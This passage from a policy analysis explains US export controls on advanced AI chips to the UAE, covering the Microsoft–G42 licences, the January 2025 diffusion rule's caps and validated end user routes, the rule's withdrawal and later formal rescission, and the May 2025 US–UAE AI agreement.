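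Emirati officials told CSIS that the programme was a promising step towards predictable rules. The January 2025 diffusion rule soon replaced it with a revised scheme.

### The first Microsoft licence

On 7 December, Axios' *Scoop* (2024) reported that the US government had approved advanced chips for a Microsoft-operated site in the UAE. One source said the approval came in September, the month the presidents met. The licence required Microsoft to keep out personnel from arms-embargoed countries and anyone on the Entity List. The restrictions covered people physically in China, the Chinese government and employees of any organisation headquartered in China. People from arms-embargoed countries, including China, also could not use the site to train AI models.

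Microsoft and the Commerce Department declined to comment, so the account of these conditions comes from unnamed sources. As described, the conditions clearly bar a Huawei employee, but it is less clear whether they bar a Chinese citizen who lives in Dubai and works for an Emirati firm. G42's own staffing policy was simpler. Semafor reported that Chinese nationals could not work at its data centres.

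Unlike Axios, Semafor reported in September that US officials had approved Nvidia chips for G42 itself earlier in the year, including a sizeable order of H100s. The two outlets may have been describing different licences, or the same one from different sources. Microsoft later called itself "one of the few companies" to get licences for the UAE under Biden, which is consistent with a separate approval for G42.

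The quantities were small compared with what the companies wanted. Microsoft's licences, which The Standard dates to 2024, allowed it to build up the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100s in the UAE, from a mix of A100s and the more powerful H100s and H200s. Executives told CSIS that G42 and Khazna were building three data centres for Microsoft with room for roughly 80,000 to 90,000 H100s. Even 21,500 H100s would have filled only about a quarter of that space.

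### Who could enforce the promises

By the end of 2024, the US and the UAE had four sets of commitments, some much more binding than others.

| Arrangement | Who made the commitments | What was public | Who could enforce them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft–G42 assurance agreement | The two companies | The subjects, not the text | The companies; no published right for either government |
| September statement on AI | The two governments | The full text | No one; it stated intentions |
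| Validated end user programme | The data-centre operator, with assurances from its government | The rules; BIS set each operator's conditions by letter | US agencies, through inspection and revocation |
| Microsoft's export licence | Microsoft | Nothing officially | BIS |

Chhabra said US enforcement of such agreements would "vary by context". Diplomats might raise a problem directly, or an American vendor might insist on compliance because it wanted to keep working with the US government.

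Critics could reasonably say that this left too much to companies with money at stake. Microsoft had to police a firm it partly owned and sold cloud services to. G42 hired and paid the outside auditor who checked whether it was removing Chinese equipment, and some US officials saw the large fee as a conflict of interest. The Lunate transfer shows how a company could technically keep a promise to give up an asset while its chairman kept it.

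Defenders of the arrangement could reasonably reply that Microsoft stood to lose far more than its stake in G42 if it let chips or computing time reach China, because it needed American licences for the UAE and other countries. At a site that Microsoft ran itself, an American company would stay in charge after delivery. BIS could also revoke the licence or refuse the next one.

The strength of that last threat depends on how many more chips the UAE wants, because revoking a licence does not bring back chips that have already arrived. In 2024 the UAE wanted a huge number of chips and had received few, so the threat was probably at its strongest.

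Both governments also pointed to the nuclear cooperation agreement, known as a 123 Agreement, that the UAE signed with the United States in 2009. The two presidents called it the "gold standard" for the next generation of technologies. Emirati officials told CSIS that their record on nuclear and space projects proved they could be trusted with sensitive technology. The comparison helps their case, but the nuclear agreement binds the UAE government, while the Microsoft agreement of April 2024 bound only two companies. The validated end user programme partly addressed this gap by asking the host government for assurances.

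Visitors from CSIS toured a 21-megawatt data centre that G42 and Khazna had built for Microsoft. Its security looked consistent with normal American commercial practice, though the visitors could not fully verify G42's claims. Whether such security is enough to keep out Chinese users and whether anyone had the power to require it are separate questions.

### Did slow licensing waste American influence?

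Other critics thought the administration had been too cautious, because delays in a policy meant to win the UAE over with chips gave Chinese companies an opening. A senior Microsoft representative told CSIS that Huawei was exploiting the slow approvals "to the extreme" to win Emirati officials back. Microsoft had an interest in faster licences, but an official at the UAE's foreign ministry also described heavy Chinese pressure. Huawei was a top-level sponsor of GITEX, Dubai's large technology fair, that October.

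Microsoft also argued that a fast approval would bring benefits for years. Its officials said that once Emirati customers had built their systems on Azure, the cost of switching would "lock" the country into American technology. CSIS was sceptical, with good reason. G42 was already the largest customer of the American chip company Cerebras, had a deal with Qualcomm, and wanted its software to run on many kinds of chip. That makes G42 hard to lock in, so a fast approval is worth less to Washington than Microsoft claimed.

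The best defence of the delay is that G42 made concessions while it waited. It scrapped expensive equipment and added security controls, and one of its executives complained that compliance costs were driving customers to less restricted rivals. Quick approval would have removed much of its incentive to make these changes. The wait was also not very long by industry standards. About eleven months passed between the October 2023 rule and the reported September 2024 licence, while Khazna expected to need 15 to 18 months to build Microsoft's largest site.

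A more damaging complaint came from an Emirati official, who said that the US controls were clear for individual companies but not for the country. His government did not know what it had to do to move out of Country Group D:4, and it was reluctant to cut more Chinese ties until it did. Another official objected to being "grouped with our crazy neighbors". In September, Microsoft's Brad Smith similarly asked Washington for "clarity and consistency". A bargain of this kind works badly if the US does not state its terms. The administration had persuaded one company to change its suppliers, but it had given the UAE government little reason to press e& to do the same.

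The Commerce Department's limited capacity was part of the reason for the slowness. Bean, in *Trump’s Reversal on AI Diffusion Controls Raises New Questions*, argued that negotiating deals country by country and enforcing them places a very heavy burden on the department. Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s AI Chip Export Push Stymied by Bureaucratic Bottleneck* (2026) described licensing bottlenecks and staff losses at BIS under the Trump administration, which wanted to sell more chips, so Biden's caution can't explain all of the slowness.

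G42's plans would have strained the system further. The three Microsoft sites totaled 160 megawatts, and G42's executives told CSIS they thought the UAE could support about 5 gigawatts, roughly thirty times as much. Bloomberg reported that by October 2024 the administration was considering capping the number of advanced chips it would license for certain countries.

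## Capping access: the UAE in the January 2025 diffusion rule

The Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the diffusion rule, on 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office. Until then US officials had concentrated on who would use chips in the UAE and what those users had promised. The rule also limited how much computing power the country could buy. Companies had until 15 May to comply, but they never had to because the Trump administration dropped the rule that month and told BIS's enforcement officials not to apply it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*.

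One weakness of the 2024 arrangements was that they depended on companies keeping their promises. A cap limited the harm a company could do by breaking them, because a buyer can do less harm with 50,000 chips than with a million.

### The case for keeping the largest clusters close to home

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) starts with what officials expected AI models to be able to do soon. It cites an intelligence assessment that such models could help armed forces and spies, make it easier for amateurs to develop weapons of mass destruction, support powerful cyberattacks and assist mass surveillance. Training the most advanced models takes thousands of chips working together for months, and leading developers were increasing the scale severalfold each year. If that continued, only the owners of very large clusters could train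 the best models, and the United States could use its control of chip exports to influence where those clusters were located.

Earlier controls had kept even small numbers of chips from countries such as China, whose armed forces could use them. BIS now argued that large numbers were a risk in any foreign country, because sending advanced models or the chips to make them abroad made theft or diversion more likely, even if the buyer was an approved company in an allied country. BIS also repeated its warning about Chinese companies that bought chips through foreign subsidiaries. This is a fair argument for a worldwide rule, since those companies could have moved their buying to another country each time BIS controlled one.

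Officials wanted some computing power to go abroad because they thought foreign companies would find uses for AI that American ones would miss, and that American developers might need large clusters overseas. They decided to let other countries have a lot of computing power, but less than the leaders had. This would give the government time to understand each generation of models, and developers time to build safeguards, before the means to train those models spread.

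People abroad could still use the best American models over the internet, with no new restrictions. Much of the case for capping chip access depends on this, because a hospital in Abu Dhabi doesn't need a training cluster to use a model trained in Texas.

Jake Sullivan, then still national security adviser, said the rule "ensures frontier AI training infrastructure remains in the United States" and close allies (the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025)). The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) added a commercial aim, that "the world's AI runs on American rails". Most of the rule's complexity comes from trying to meet both aims, which conflict because the first requires limiting chip exports and the second requires selling chips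 abroad.

### Exempted, barred and capped countries

The rule required a licence to send the most powerful class of AI chips to any country, and it set different terms for three groups of countries.

Companies in 18 places could buy chips without applying for a licence. Twelve were in Europe: the United Kingdom, Ireland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Belgium, the Netherlands, Denmark, Norway, Sweden and Finland. The others were Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand. BIS required each government to have measures against the diversion of advanced technology, and each country to have an "ecosystem" in which firms would use advanced AI to serve interests the country shared with the United States. The buyer's headquarters also had to be in an exempted country, so an Emirati company could not avoid the rule by putting its data centre in Paris.

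The rule kept the existing presumption of denial for Macau and countries under a US arms embargo. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* lists 22 such countries, including China, Russia, Iran, Iraq and Lebanon.

Every other country, including the UAE, was in what became known as the middle tier. Each had a total allocation of 790 million TPP, a measure of computing power, for 2025 to 2027. BIS would presume approval of licence applications until the chips it had licensed for a country reached that total, and would then apply a policy of denial. Chips delivered before 2025 did not count, and chips that broke or left the country freed up room. Licences would generally last one year instead of four. BIS planned to publish each country's running total.

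Every middle-tier country had the same allocation, so the UAE had as much as India, which has more than a hundred times as many people. The allocation covered only the most powerful class of chips. The UAE still needed licences for the weaker class of data-centre chips because of its missile listing, but those chips did not count towards the allocation.

A government could up to double its country's allocation if it gave Washington satisfactory assurances about protecting the chips. The White House said such agreements would align the country with the United States on export controls, clean energy and technology security. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 740* (2025) has a space for listing governments that had given these assurances, but the version of 25 February 2025 listed none.

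### Ways to exceed the cap

Small orders did not need a licence. A single buyer could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year this way, or about 1,700 H100s, and none of it counted against the national allocation. The buyer had to certify that it was within the limit, and the exporter had to send BIS a copy of the certification. The White House said that the overwhelming majority of chip orders were this small, especially those from universities, hospitals and research organisations.

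It is unclear whether buyers in the UAE could have used this small-order exception. Its own terms exclude only Macau, arms-embargoed countries and companies based in them. But the rule also revised the general list of exceptions for AI chip exports to countries in Country Group D:4, which then included the UAE, and that list leaves out the small-order exception. Read literally, this would have shut Emirati buyers out. The omission was probably a drafting mistake, since BIS announced the exception as open to every country not under an arms embargo.

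Large buyers could apply to become validated end users. BIS had opened this programme to data centres the previous autumn and now split it in two.

A universal validated end user had to have its headquarters in the United States or one of the 18 exempted places. With a single approval, it could build data centres in any country outside the barred group. It could put at most 7 per cent of its worldwide AI computing power in any one middle-tier country, and at most 25 per cent in all of them together. An American company also had to keep at least half of its computing power in the United States. BIS aimed to decide complete applications within 30 days, but the company then had to give 180 days' notice before shipping chips to a new site.

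A national validated end user could come from any country outside the barred group, but needed a separate approval for each country where it built data centers. Its limit was a quantity rather than a percentage and rose every quarter, from 633 million TPP in early 2025 to 5.064 billion in 2027. BIS estimated the cluster size developers would need to train the most advanced models, and set the limits about 12 months behind that estimate.

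Purchases by either kind of validated user did not count against the host country's allocation. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* gave the example of a company whose purchases counted against the country's allocation until it gained national validated user status, after which it had its own allocation.

### What the UAE could have received

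The national allocation equaled about 49,900 H100s, which the White House rounded to 50,000 "advanced GPUs" without naming a model. Newer chips with twice the H100's TPP would use up the allocation twice as fast, so it would cover only half as many.

| Route into the UAE | Limit | Equivalent in H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary licences | 790 million TPP for the country, 2025 to 2027 | About 49,900 |
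| Ordinary licences, if the UAE government gave assurances | Up to 1.58 billion TPP | Up to about 99,800 |
| Small orders, if available to the UAE | 26.9 million TPP per buyer per year | About 1,700 |
| Universal validated end user | 7 per cent of the company's worldwide AI computing power | 70,000 for a company that owns the equivalent of one million |
| National validated end user | 633 million TPP in early 2025, rising to 5.064 billion in 2027 | About 40,000, rising to about 320,000 |

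An American cloud company with universal status could have installed up to 7 per cent of its worldwide computing power in the UAE. Once it owned the equivalent of about 713,000 H100s, that share would have exceeded the whole national allocation of about 49,900. The three data centres that G42 and Khazna were building for Microsoft had room for 80,000 to 90,000 H100s, and Microsoft would have needed the equivalent of roughly 1.1 to 1.3 million worldwide to fill them. The 7 per cent limit applied to each company separately, so several American firms could each have built up to that share in the UAE.

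The UAE would have had to compete for that capacity. A company that put 7 per cent of its computing power in each of three middle-tier countries would have had only 4 per cent left for all the others. The White House expected the 7 per cent to amount to "hundreds of thousands of chips". If that figure was for a single country, a company would have needed nearly three million chips in total to reach it.

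The rule would also have prevented Microsoft from buying chips under its own approval and handing them to G42 to run. If one company owned the chips and another operated them, both would have needed universal status, which G42 could not get because its headquarters are in Abu Dhabi.

G42 could apply for ordinary licences and share the national allocation with other Emirati buyers, or it could seek national status, which the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, described using G42 as an example. National status would have allowed it about 320,000 H100s by 2027, more than six times the national allocation. G42 would still have wanted more. Its executives thought the UAE could support about 5 gigawatts of data centres, though they did not expect to fill that capacity by 2027. At the density of the Microsoft sites, that would be enough for at least 2.5 million H100s.

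The conditions for national status went further than anything G42 had publicly agreed to. G42, with its parents and subsidiaries, would have had to show that it no longer depended on Chinese companies for AI chips or advanced networking equipment, and report joint ventures with any company based in China. It could not have given unescorted access to anyone who had worked for the Chinese government or for an organisation on the Entity List. It would also have had to explain how it could verify that the chips were still in the UAE. BIS suggested measuring how long signals took to travel between the chips and secure servers nearby.

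G42 would also have needed either a record of respecting human rights or a credible plan to do so. CSIS cites a January 2025 *Wired* feature about DarkMatter, a state-controlled Emirati company that spied on journalists and activists and was dissolved after a scandal in 2019. G42 reportedly absorbed large parts of DarkMatter. BIS could have accepted a plan from G42, but this history would have made the application harder.

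G42 may not have been able to qualify on its own. One part of the rule made a company eligible only if its government had an arrangement with the United States, but another provided only that officials "may" seek assurances from that government before approving an application. Sullivan and Sheikh Tahnoon's September 2024 statement might have led to an arrangement, but it only listed intentions. On the stricter reading, the UAE still had to sign an arrangement before G42 could get its 320,000 chips.

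Validated users also could not train the most advanced models in the UAE. The ban covered closed models (those whose developers do not publish the "weights", the numbers a model learns in training) that took 10^26 or more computing operations to train, unless a published model was already as capable. It applied to Microsoft as well as G42, so even a very large American data centre in Abu Dhabi would mostly have served models trained elsewhere. Microsoft could have run such models there for customers and done limited further training on them. G42 could not have held them in a data centre that it owned and ran itself, because outside the exempted countries the rule allowed validated users to store the weights only in facilities that a company from the United States or an exempted country owned or operated.

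The caps alone would not have prevented such training. At the H100's top speed of 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations a second, 49,900 chips would take about 23 days to perform 10^26 operations, or a little under two months at 40 per cent of that speed. The allocation would therefore have kept the UAE behind the leading developers only as long as those developers kept building much larger clusters, as BIS expected.

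### Why a Major Defense Partner was in the middle tier

Four months after Biden made the UAE a Major Defense Partner, the rule put it in the middle tier along with India, the only other country with that designation.

BIS published its two tests and the list of places that had passed, but did not explain how it had judged each of the others, including the UAE. The defence title evidently wasn't enough, since neither country that held it was exempt. The title concerns military cooperation, while BIS's tests concern whether a government can stop technology from leaking and what its companies will do with AI, so a close military partner could still fail them.

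Outside experts have suggested reasons that would fit those tests. Shortly after the rule came out, CSIS saw substantial risks in sending large numbers of chips to a "nondemocratic country with strong ties to China". It noted that China was the UAE's largest trading partner, with $82 billion in non-oil trade in 2023, and also cited the risk of remote access. Officials had raised similar worries about G42 since 2023, so they may well have had these risks in mind. But this is an inference, and the other countries in the middle tier are a reason to be careful with it. Fortune's *Nvidia lashes out at Biden administration sweeping last minute export controls* (2025) pointed out that the restrictions also covered Mexico, Switzerland, Israel and Poland, a NATO ally, so a country could miss the exempt list without having close ties to Beijing.

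The placement also changed less for the UAE than for some of the others. Emirati buyers had needed a licence since 2023, while Polish buyers now needed one for the first time. The UAE lost the possibility of unlimited approvals, which the earlier rules allowed in principle but BIS had been slow to grant. In return, it got a published cap and a way to double it.

The Biden administration's support for the partnership between Microsoft and G42 was more compatible with the constraints it imposed at the same time than *U.S. AI Statecraft*, from Georgetown University's CSET, suggests. Under the diffusion rule, an American company that ran its own data centres could build a lot in the UAE, as could an Emirati company that accepted inspection and had its government vouch for it. All other buyers shared an allowance of 50,000 chips. These were roughly the terms that officials had been negotiating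 with G42 for a year, extended to more than a hundred countries.

### The objections

On the day the rule came out, Nvidia issued a statement by Ned Finkle, its vice president of government affairs, calling it a "regulatory morass" that officials had "drafted in secret and without proper legislative review". The White House said it had spent ten months consulting industry, members of Congress from both parties and foreign partners. Companies clearly knew about the rule in advance. Ken Glueck, an executive vice president at the software and cloud company Oracle, had criticised the proposal by name in December and again on 5 January, when he had evidently read a near-final draft, according to Breaking Defense (2025).

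The public had no chance to comment before BIS published the rule, because export control law let the agency skip the usual round of comments on a proposed rule. BIS asked for comments afterwards, and its docket had 67 by mid-May (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). This was a poor way to make a policy for the whole world in an administration's last week, although "secret" would be too strong a word for it.

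Finkle also said the rule would control technology "already widely available in mainstream gaming PCs", and so would do nothing for security. This is misleading because, although some gaming chips are powerful enough to fall under the controls, BIS already had a licence exception for chips not designed or marketed for data centres. The diffusion rule extended that exception to every country outside the barred group, so a shop in Dubai could keep importing gaming cards without a licence.

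Nvidia had a stronger case when it accused the administration of trying to "rig market outcomes". The percentage limits favoured companies that already owned a lot of chips. A company with a million H100s could put 70,000 in the UAE, while a rival with 100,000 could put only 7,000 there, too few for one of the larger Microsoft sites. BIS used percentages for security reasons, to keep most of each company's computing power in trusted countries however fast the company grew. But the limits put smaller cloud companies with ambitious plans abroad at the greatest disadvantage.

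Oracle objected mainly to the rule's breadth. In *Export Control Diffusion Confusion*, Glueck (2025) called the rule "highly complex and wildly overbroad" and predicted that it would be among the most destructive ever to hit the American technology industry. He did not dispute the goal, and wrote in a later post, *America Last* (Glueck, 2025), that there was "no daylight" between the industry and China hawks on the importance of beating China in AI.

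The administration replied that most buyers would hardly notice the rule. Small orders needed no licence, the exempted countries could buy freely, and BIS estimated that the rule would add only about 800 submissions to its workload. This is a better response to the criticism that the rule was too broad than to the criticism that it was too complex. The rule created three new licence exceptions and two kinds of validated user, each with its own limits, and at least two of its provisions on the UAE's options were unclear or inconsistent. BIS was also struggling to process the licence applications it already had.

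Oracle and other critics also argued that the rule would cause the United States to lose foreign markets to China. Glueck (2024), in *Flood the Zone or Circle the Wagons*, wrote that the draft "guarantees" that the United States would cede most of the world's advanced AI projects to China. Breaking Defense compared the rule to US limits on drone exports, after which Chinese drones spread around the world. The comparison holds only if China can supply AI chips in similar quantities, and it leaves open whether the UAE would have bought from Huawei. "Guarantees" is also hard to reconcile with a rule that let American cloud companies build large data centres in the UAE.

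CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* argued that the rule could encourage the Chinese AI it was meant to hold back, even without Chinese chips. The rule would give middle-tier countries a reason to turn to open-source models, which anyone can download, and China contributed more of these than any other country. Defenders could answer that the rule did not restrict published models, including American ones, and that people in middle-tier countries could still use the best closed models online.

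That answer would satisfy most businesses, but probably not the Emirati leadership. The UAE wants AI to generate 20 percent of its non-oil economy by 2031, and a foreign official told CSIS that several of its leaders are "true believers" in artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at most tasks. The rule offered the UAE the use of other developers' models, but a government with those beliefs wants to train its own.

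Defenders also said that few countries would feel the limits, because most data centres were in the United States and the exempted countries anyway. CSIS replied that they were ignoring Malaysia, which was on course to have the world's third-largest data-centre industry by 2026, as well as India, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia and Singapore. The defenders were right that the cap mattered in only a handful of countries, because nobody in most of the middle tier planned to buy anywhere near 50,000 H100s. But those few countries had the money and ambition to build large clusters, and the United States had the most to lose by offending them.

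Microsoft had asked Washington for clarity and consistency in September 2024, and the rule was an improvement in that respect because the company would have known how much it could build in the UAE and how much notice it had to give. Emirati officials had wanted to know what their country had to do to escape its classification. The rule specified that assurances could double the UAE's allocation, but not what would move the country onto the exempt list.

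## Selling to partners: the rule's withdrawal and the May 2025 agreements

The diffusion rule aimed to get the world using American AI and to keep the largest computing clusters in the United States and its close allies. The Trump administration kept the first aim and largely gave up the second. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, it announced that it was withdrawing the rule. On 15 May, while President Trump was in Abu Dhabi, the US and UAE governments announced an AI agreement.

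### The argument for selling

David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, made the public case for the Gulf deals most often. CEPA's *Mideast AI Bonanza Risks Undercutting US Chip Controls* quotes his claim that they would "cement American technology as the global standard — before our competitors can catch up".

The part about competitors matters most. American chips are the best available, but that may not last. Once a country's engineers have written software for one company's chips, switching to another's takes time and money. If Washington refuses to sell to a country that wants large data centres, that country may buy from China as soon as Chinese chips are good enough, and then stay with them. On this reasoning, selling early protects American security because it makes foreign governments and companies depend on suppliers that must obey US law.

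In the Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called extending the American "tech stack" to the UAE a "major milestone" on the way to "U.S. AI dominance". The stack is the chips, cloud services and AI models that American companies can sell together. By July, Trump had made this general policy by signing an executive order to promote exports of the stack. CSET quotes his science and technology director, Michael Kratsios, as saying he wanted "the entire world to be running on an American artificial intelligence stack".

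Biden's White House had wanted much the same thing when it wrote about "American rails", but the two administrations disagreed about how many chips a country like the UAE could safely have. In Riyadh on the day of the withdrawal, Sacks complained that the diffusion rule "literally restricted the diffusion or proliferation of American technology all over the world", according to Economy Middle East's *U.S. seeks stronger tech ties with Saudi Arabia, Middle East partners*. He also said that export controls were "never intended to capture friends, allies, strategic partners", according to *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China*, a Reuters story published by KSL. That is a fair description of the first chip controls in October 2022, which were aimed at China, but it is wrong about the October 2023 rule, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote specifically to cover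 other countries, including those with AI ties to China.

Sacks generally distrusted this kind of regulation. The Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, linked the Gulf deals to his view that Washington likes to control things and that "we've got to let the private sector cook."

The urgency of the argument depends on how soon China could supply chips to a country like the UAE. Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump's AI Deals in the Gulf*, published soon after the trip, doubted that China could export anything like the promised quantities in the short term. But supporters of selling can accept this and still want to move quickly, because they want to win customers before China has the chips.

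BIS's other reason for the diffusion rule is harder to answer. It had argued in January that very large numbers of chips were a risk in any foreign country, even with an honest buyer. In May, Sacks and Lutnick talked mainly about diversion to China. A promise to keep Chinese users out does not limit what the host country itself might do with the chips.

Sacks was still making this case in March 2026, when he called the decision to let the UAE buy powerful chips a turning point in making American technology dominant, according to Combs (2026) in *UAE's use of American GPUs makes US tech a 'dominant standard'*.

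### The announcement of 13 May

In *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security justified the withdrawal by saying that the rule would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies with paperwork, and damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". The last objection applies more to Poland than to the UAE, whose buyers had already needed licences for more than a year.

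Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary of commerce who runs BIS, told its enforcement officials not to enforce the rule. He called Biden's AI policies "ill-conceived and counterproductive" and promised "a bold, inclusive strategy to American AI technology with trusted foreign countries" while keeping the technology from adversaries. BIS said it would publish a regulation to formalise the rescission and later a replacement rule, but gave no date for either.

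Kessler did not say which countries were trusted or how a country could become one. The diffusion rule had at least set out two tests and listed the 18 places that passed them. For the UAE, the answer came two days later in a negotiated deal. Just Security expected bilateral bargaining, including over chips, to play a larger part than under earlier administrations.

### The guidance on Huawei chips and diversion

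BIS issued three guidance documents the same day, and they were stricter than the rest of the announcement. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* points out that the guidance documents are not regulations. They explain how BIS interprets the existing rules, and ignoring them can count against a company in an enforcement case.

One document concerned Chinese AI chips, including certain models of Huawei's Ascend. General Prohibition 10, a long-standing part of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), forbids anyone to deal in an item if they know that someone has broken the regulations involving it. BIS said that Chinese companies had probably used American software, technology or equipment without permission to design or make their advanced chips. It therefore presumed that the prohibition applied to any Chinese chip powerful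 enough to meet its definition of an advanced one. A company anywhere in the world that used such chips without authorisation could face criminal or administrative penalties. BIS made an allowance for companies that obtained a chip only to test what it could do.

The warning gave Emirati companies another reason to buy American chips. A data-centre operator in Abu Dhabi that installed Ascend chips would now run a legal risk with the same agency that decided whether it could buy from Nvidia. The administration was therefore relying on legal risk as well as the appeal of American products to win the market.

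Another document covered AI training for Chinese customers and applied both to chip sellers and to companies that rent out computing power. According to Morrison Foerster, the exporter, or an American providing support, first asks whether the chips will train AI models for a customer located or headquartered in an arms-embargoed country such as China. If so, that is a warning sign that calls for further inquiry. The company needs a licence if it then knows that the model will support military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. Under the EAR, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, so a company can't avoid the requirement by not investigating.

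This covered some but not all of the remote access that the October 2023 rule had not restricted. A Chinese retailer that rented chips in Dubai to train a shopping model would trigger the warning, but the supplier might still not need a licence.

In the third document, BIS listed signs of diversion and ways to check for it. It advised exporters to be suspicious of a customer that had never bought such chips before October 2022, that shared an address with a company on a US restriction list, or whose final delivery address and parent company the exporter could not establish. BIS suggested checking who owned the customer, asking for a signed statement of how it would use the chips, and visiting the data centre or sending an independent auditor. The first warning sign would apply to every data-centre company founded since 2022, which in the Gulf must include many legitimate buyers.

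### What "rescission" meant in law

The Commerce Department called its announcement a rescission, but BIS could remove the rule from the EAR only by publishing another rule. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance on Huawei ICs* accordingly described the rescission as only "initiated". The caps, the validated user limits and the worldwide licence requirement all stayed in the regulations, but from 13 May officials would not punish anyone for ignoring them.

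How the rule's withdrawal affected a country depended on the export controls it had faced before January 2025. Polish buyers could again buy AI chips without a licence, while Emirati buyers returned to the October 2023 licence requirement because the UAE was still in Country Group D:4, which covers missile technology. The UAE no longer faced a national cap, but Nvidia still needed a licence to ship H100s to Abu Dhabi.

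In July 2026, BIS confirmed in the Federal Register that the regulations still contained a worldwide licence requirement for the most powerful class of chips. BIS was enforcing this requirement only for the countries and companies that the October 2023 rule had covered.

The surviving licence requirement was useful to American negotiators because the UAE needed licences that only Washington could grant, and so had a reason to make promises. Just Security attributed US leverage in the Gulf to this existing requirement, which it incorrectly called a "ban". The administration would have had to impose new licence requirements to get the same leverage over a country like Poland.

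Leaving the diffusion rule on the books without enforcing it also caused confusion. Morrison Foerster noted in 2025 that BIS had not said what would happen to the rule's controls on model weights. Some companies were also unsure whether foreign subsidiaries of Chinese firms still needed licences, since the rule had restated older requirements along with its new ones. BIS issued guidance on 31 May 2026, more than a year after the announcement, confirming that these subsidiaries still needed licences. Mondaq's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* explains that the guidance was a response to this confusion.

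On 19 November 2026, about eighteen months after the announcement, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) formally rescinded the diffusion rule's worldwide licence requirement and most of its other provisions in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rescinded provisions included several licence exceptions and the controls on model weights. BIS kept a licence exception for chip manufacturing and continued to apply its controls worldwide to chips made abroad with American technology.

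BIS wrote in November that the diffusion rule "has never been enforced", which is true of its caps but less clearly true of its worldwide licence requirement. When BIS removed the UAE from country group D:4 in July 2026, the UAE was no longer in any of the groups for which BIS was enforcing that requirement, but BIS announced that it would keep enforcing it for the UAE, except for approved buyers. For the weaker class of data-centre chips, the licence requirement covered only the listed country groups, so BIS had to add the UAE to the regulation by name. For a few months, the licence requirement for the most powerful chips going to unapproved Emirati buyers therefore seems to have depended on the text of a rule that the administration had disowned.

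Whether BIS ever issued the promised replacement depends partly on what counts as one. The closest is the November 2026 rule, which restricts data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese-headquartered companies. It also adds a licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS saw a high risk of diversion. The rule has no national caps or worldwide tiers, and in its summary BIS presented it as a formal end to the diffusion rule rather than as the replacement.

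### The agreement announced in Abu Dhabi

The governments published little of what they had agreed on 15 May 2025. The Department of Commerce and the UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2025) released the same text, *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation*, which is four short paragraphs long and does not mention chips. It sets up a "US-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership" based on "joint commitments" that it does not list. Under the framework, the United States would "facilitate deeper technology cooperation", the governments would make it easier for Emirati funds to invest in America, and a working group would start within 30 days to carry this out and monitor progress.

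The centrepiece was a planned 5-gigawatt data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi, which G42 would build and operate with American partners, starting with 1 gigawatt. Just Security said the campus could eventually support up to 2.5 million of Nvidia's B200 chips. Elon Musk's Colossus in Tennessee, then the world's largest AI cluster, had 200,000 high-end chips.

The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures $200 Billion in New U.S.-UAE Deals* (2025) announced that the two countries had signed an AI agreement and described two Emirati commitments that are missing from the four paragraphs of published text. The signed agreement evidently contained more than was published.

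The UAE promised to "invest in, build, or finance" data centres in the United States at least as large and as powerful as those in the UAE. Sacks called this a matching investment provision. It somewhat resembles the diffusion rule's requirement that an American company with universal validated status keep at least half of its AI computing power in the United States, because building one unit there for every unit in the UAE also puts half of the total in each country. But the diffusion rule also limited each such company to placing 7 per cent of its AI computing power in any one middle-tier country, and nothing published in May 2025 set a similar limit.

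The word "finance" could cover a loan to an American data centre that someone would have built anyway. It is also unclear whether the UAE had to match the Abu Dhabi campus with a single American site of the same size or could spread the money over many smaller ones. Smaller sites would not necessarily address the diffusion rule's old concern about where the largest clusters would be. Just Security cites an unnamed administration official who suggested that the G42 deal could put the most powerful AI training facility of 2029 in the UAE instead of the United States.

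The UAE also committed to bring its national security regulations closer to American ones, "including strong protections to prevent the diversion of U.S.-origin technology". The White House did not say which Emirati laws would change or by when. The Commerce Department added that the two countries would strengthen "know your customer" checks at the campus, whose computing power they had reserved for large American cloud companies and "approved cloud service providers".

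None of these published commitments required the UAE to give up Chinese technology in general. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, told Reuters that the shift "doesn't mean abandoning China" but adopting American standards for computing, cloud services and chip supply. Emirati officials had been willing to offer something close to this in 2024, when they limited the separation from China to AI.

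### The reported chip numbers

The best-known term of the deal comes from unnamed sources, who told Reuters that the UAE "could be allowed" to import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, starting in 2025. Reuters noted that neither the White House nor the Commerce Department had mentioned greater access to advanced chips in its statement. Just Security, citing media reports, wrote that a fifth of the chips would go to G42 and the rest to American companies operating in the Abu Dhabi cluster. Axios' *Trump's AI deals in Gulf stir China fears back home* (2025) cited reports of more than a million chips in total, which is consistent with 500,000 a year over several years.

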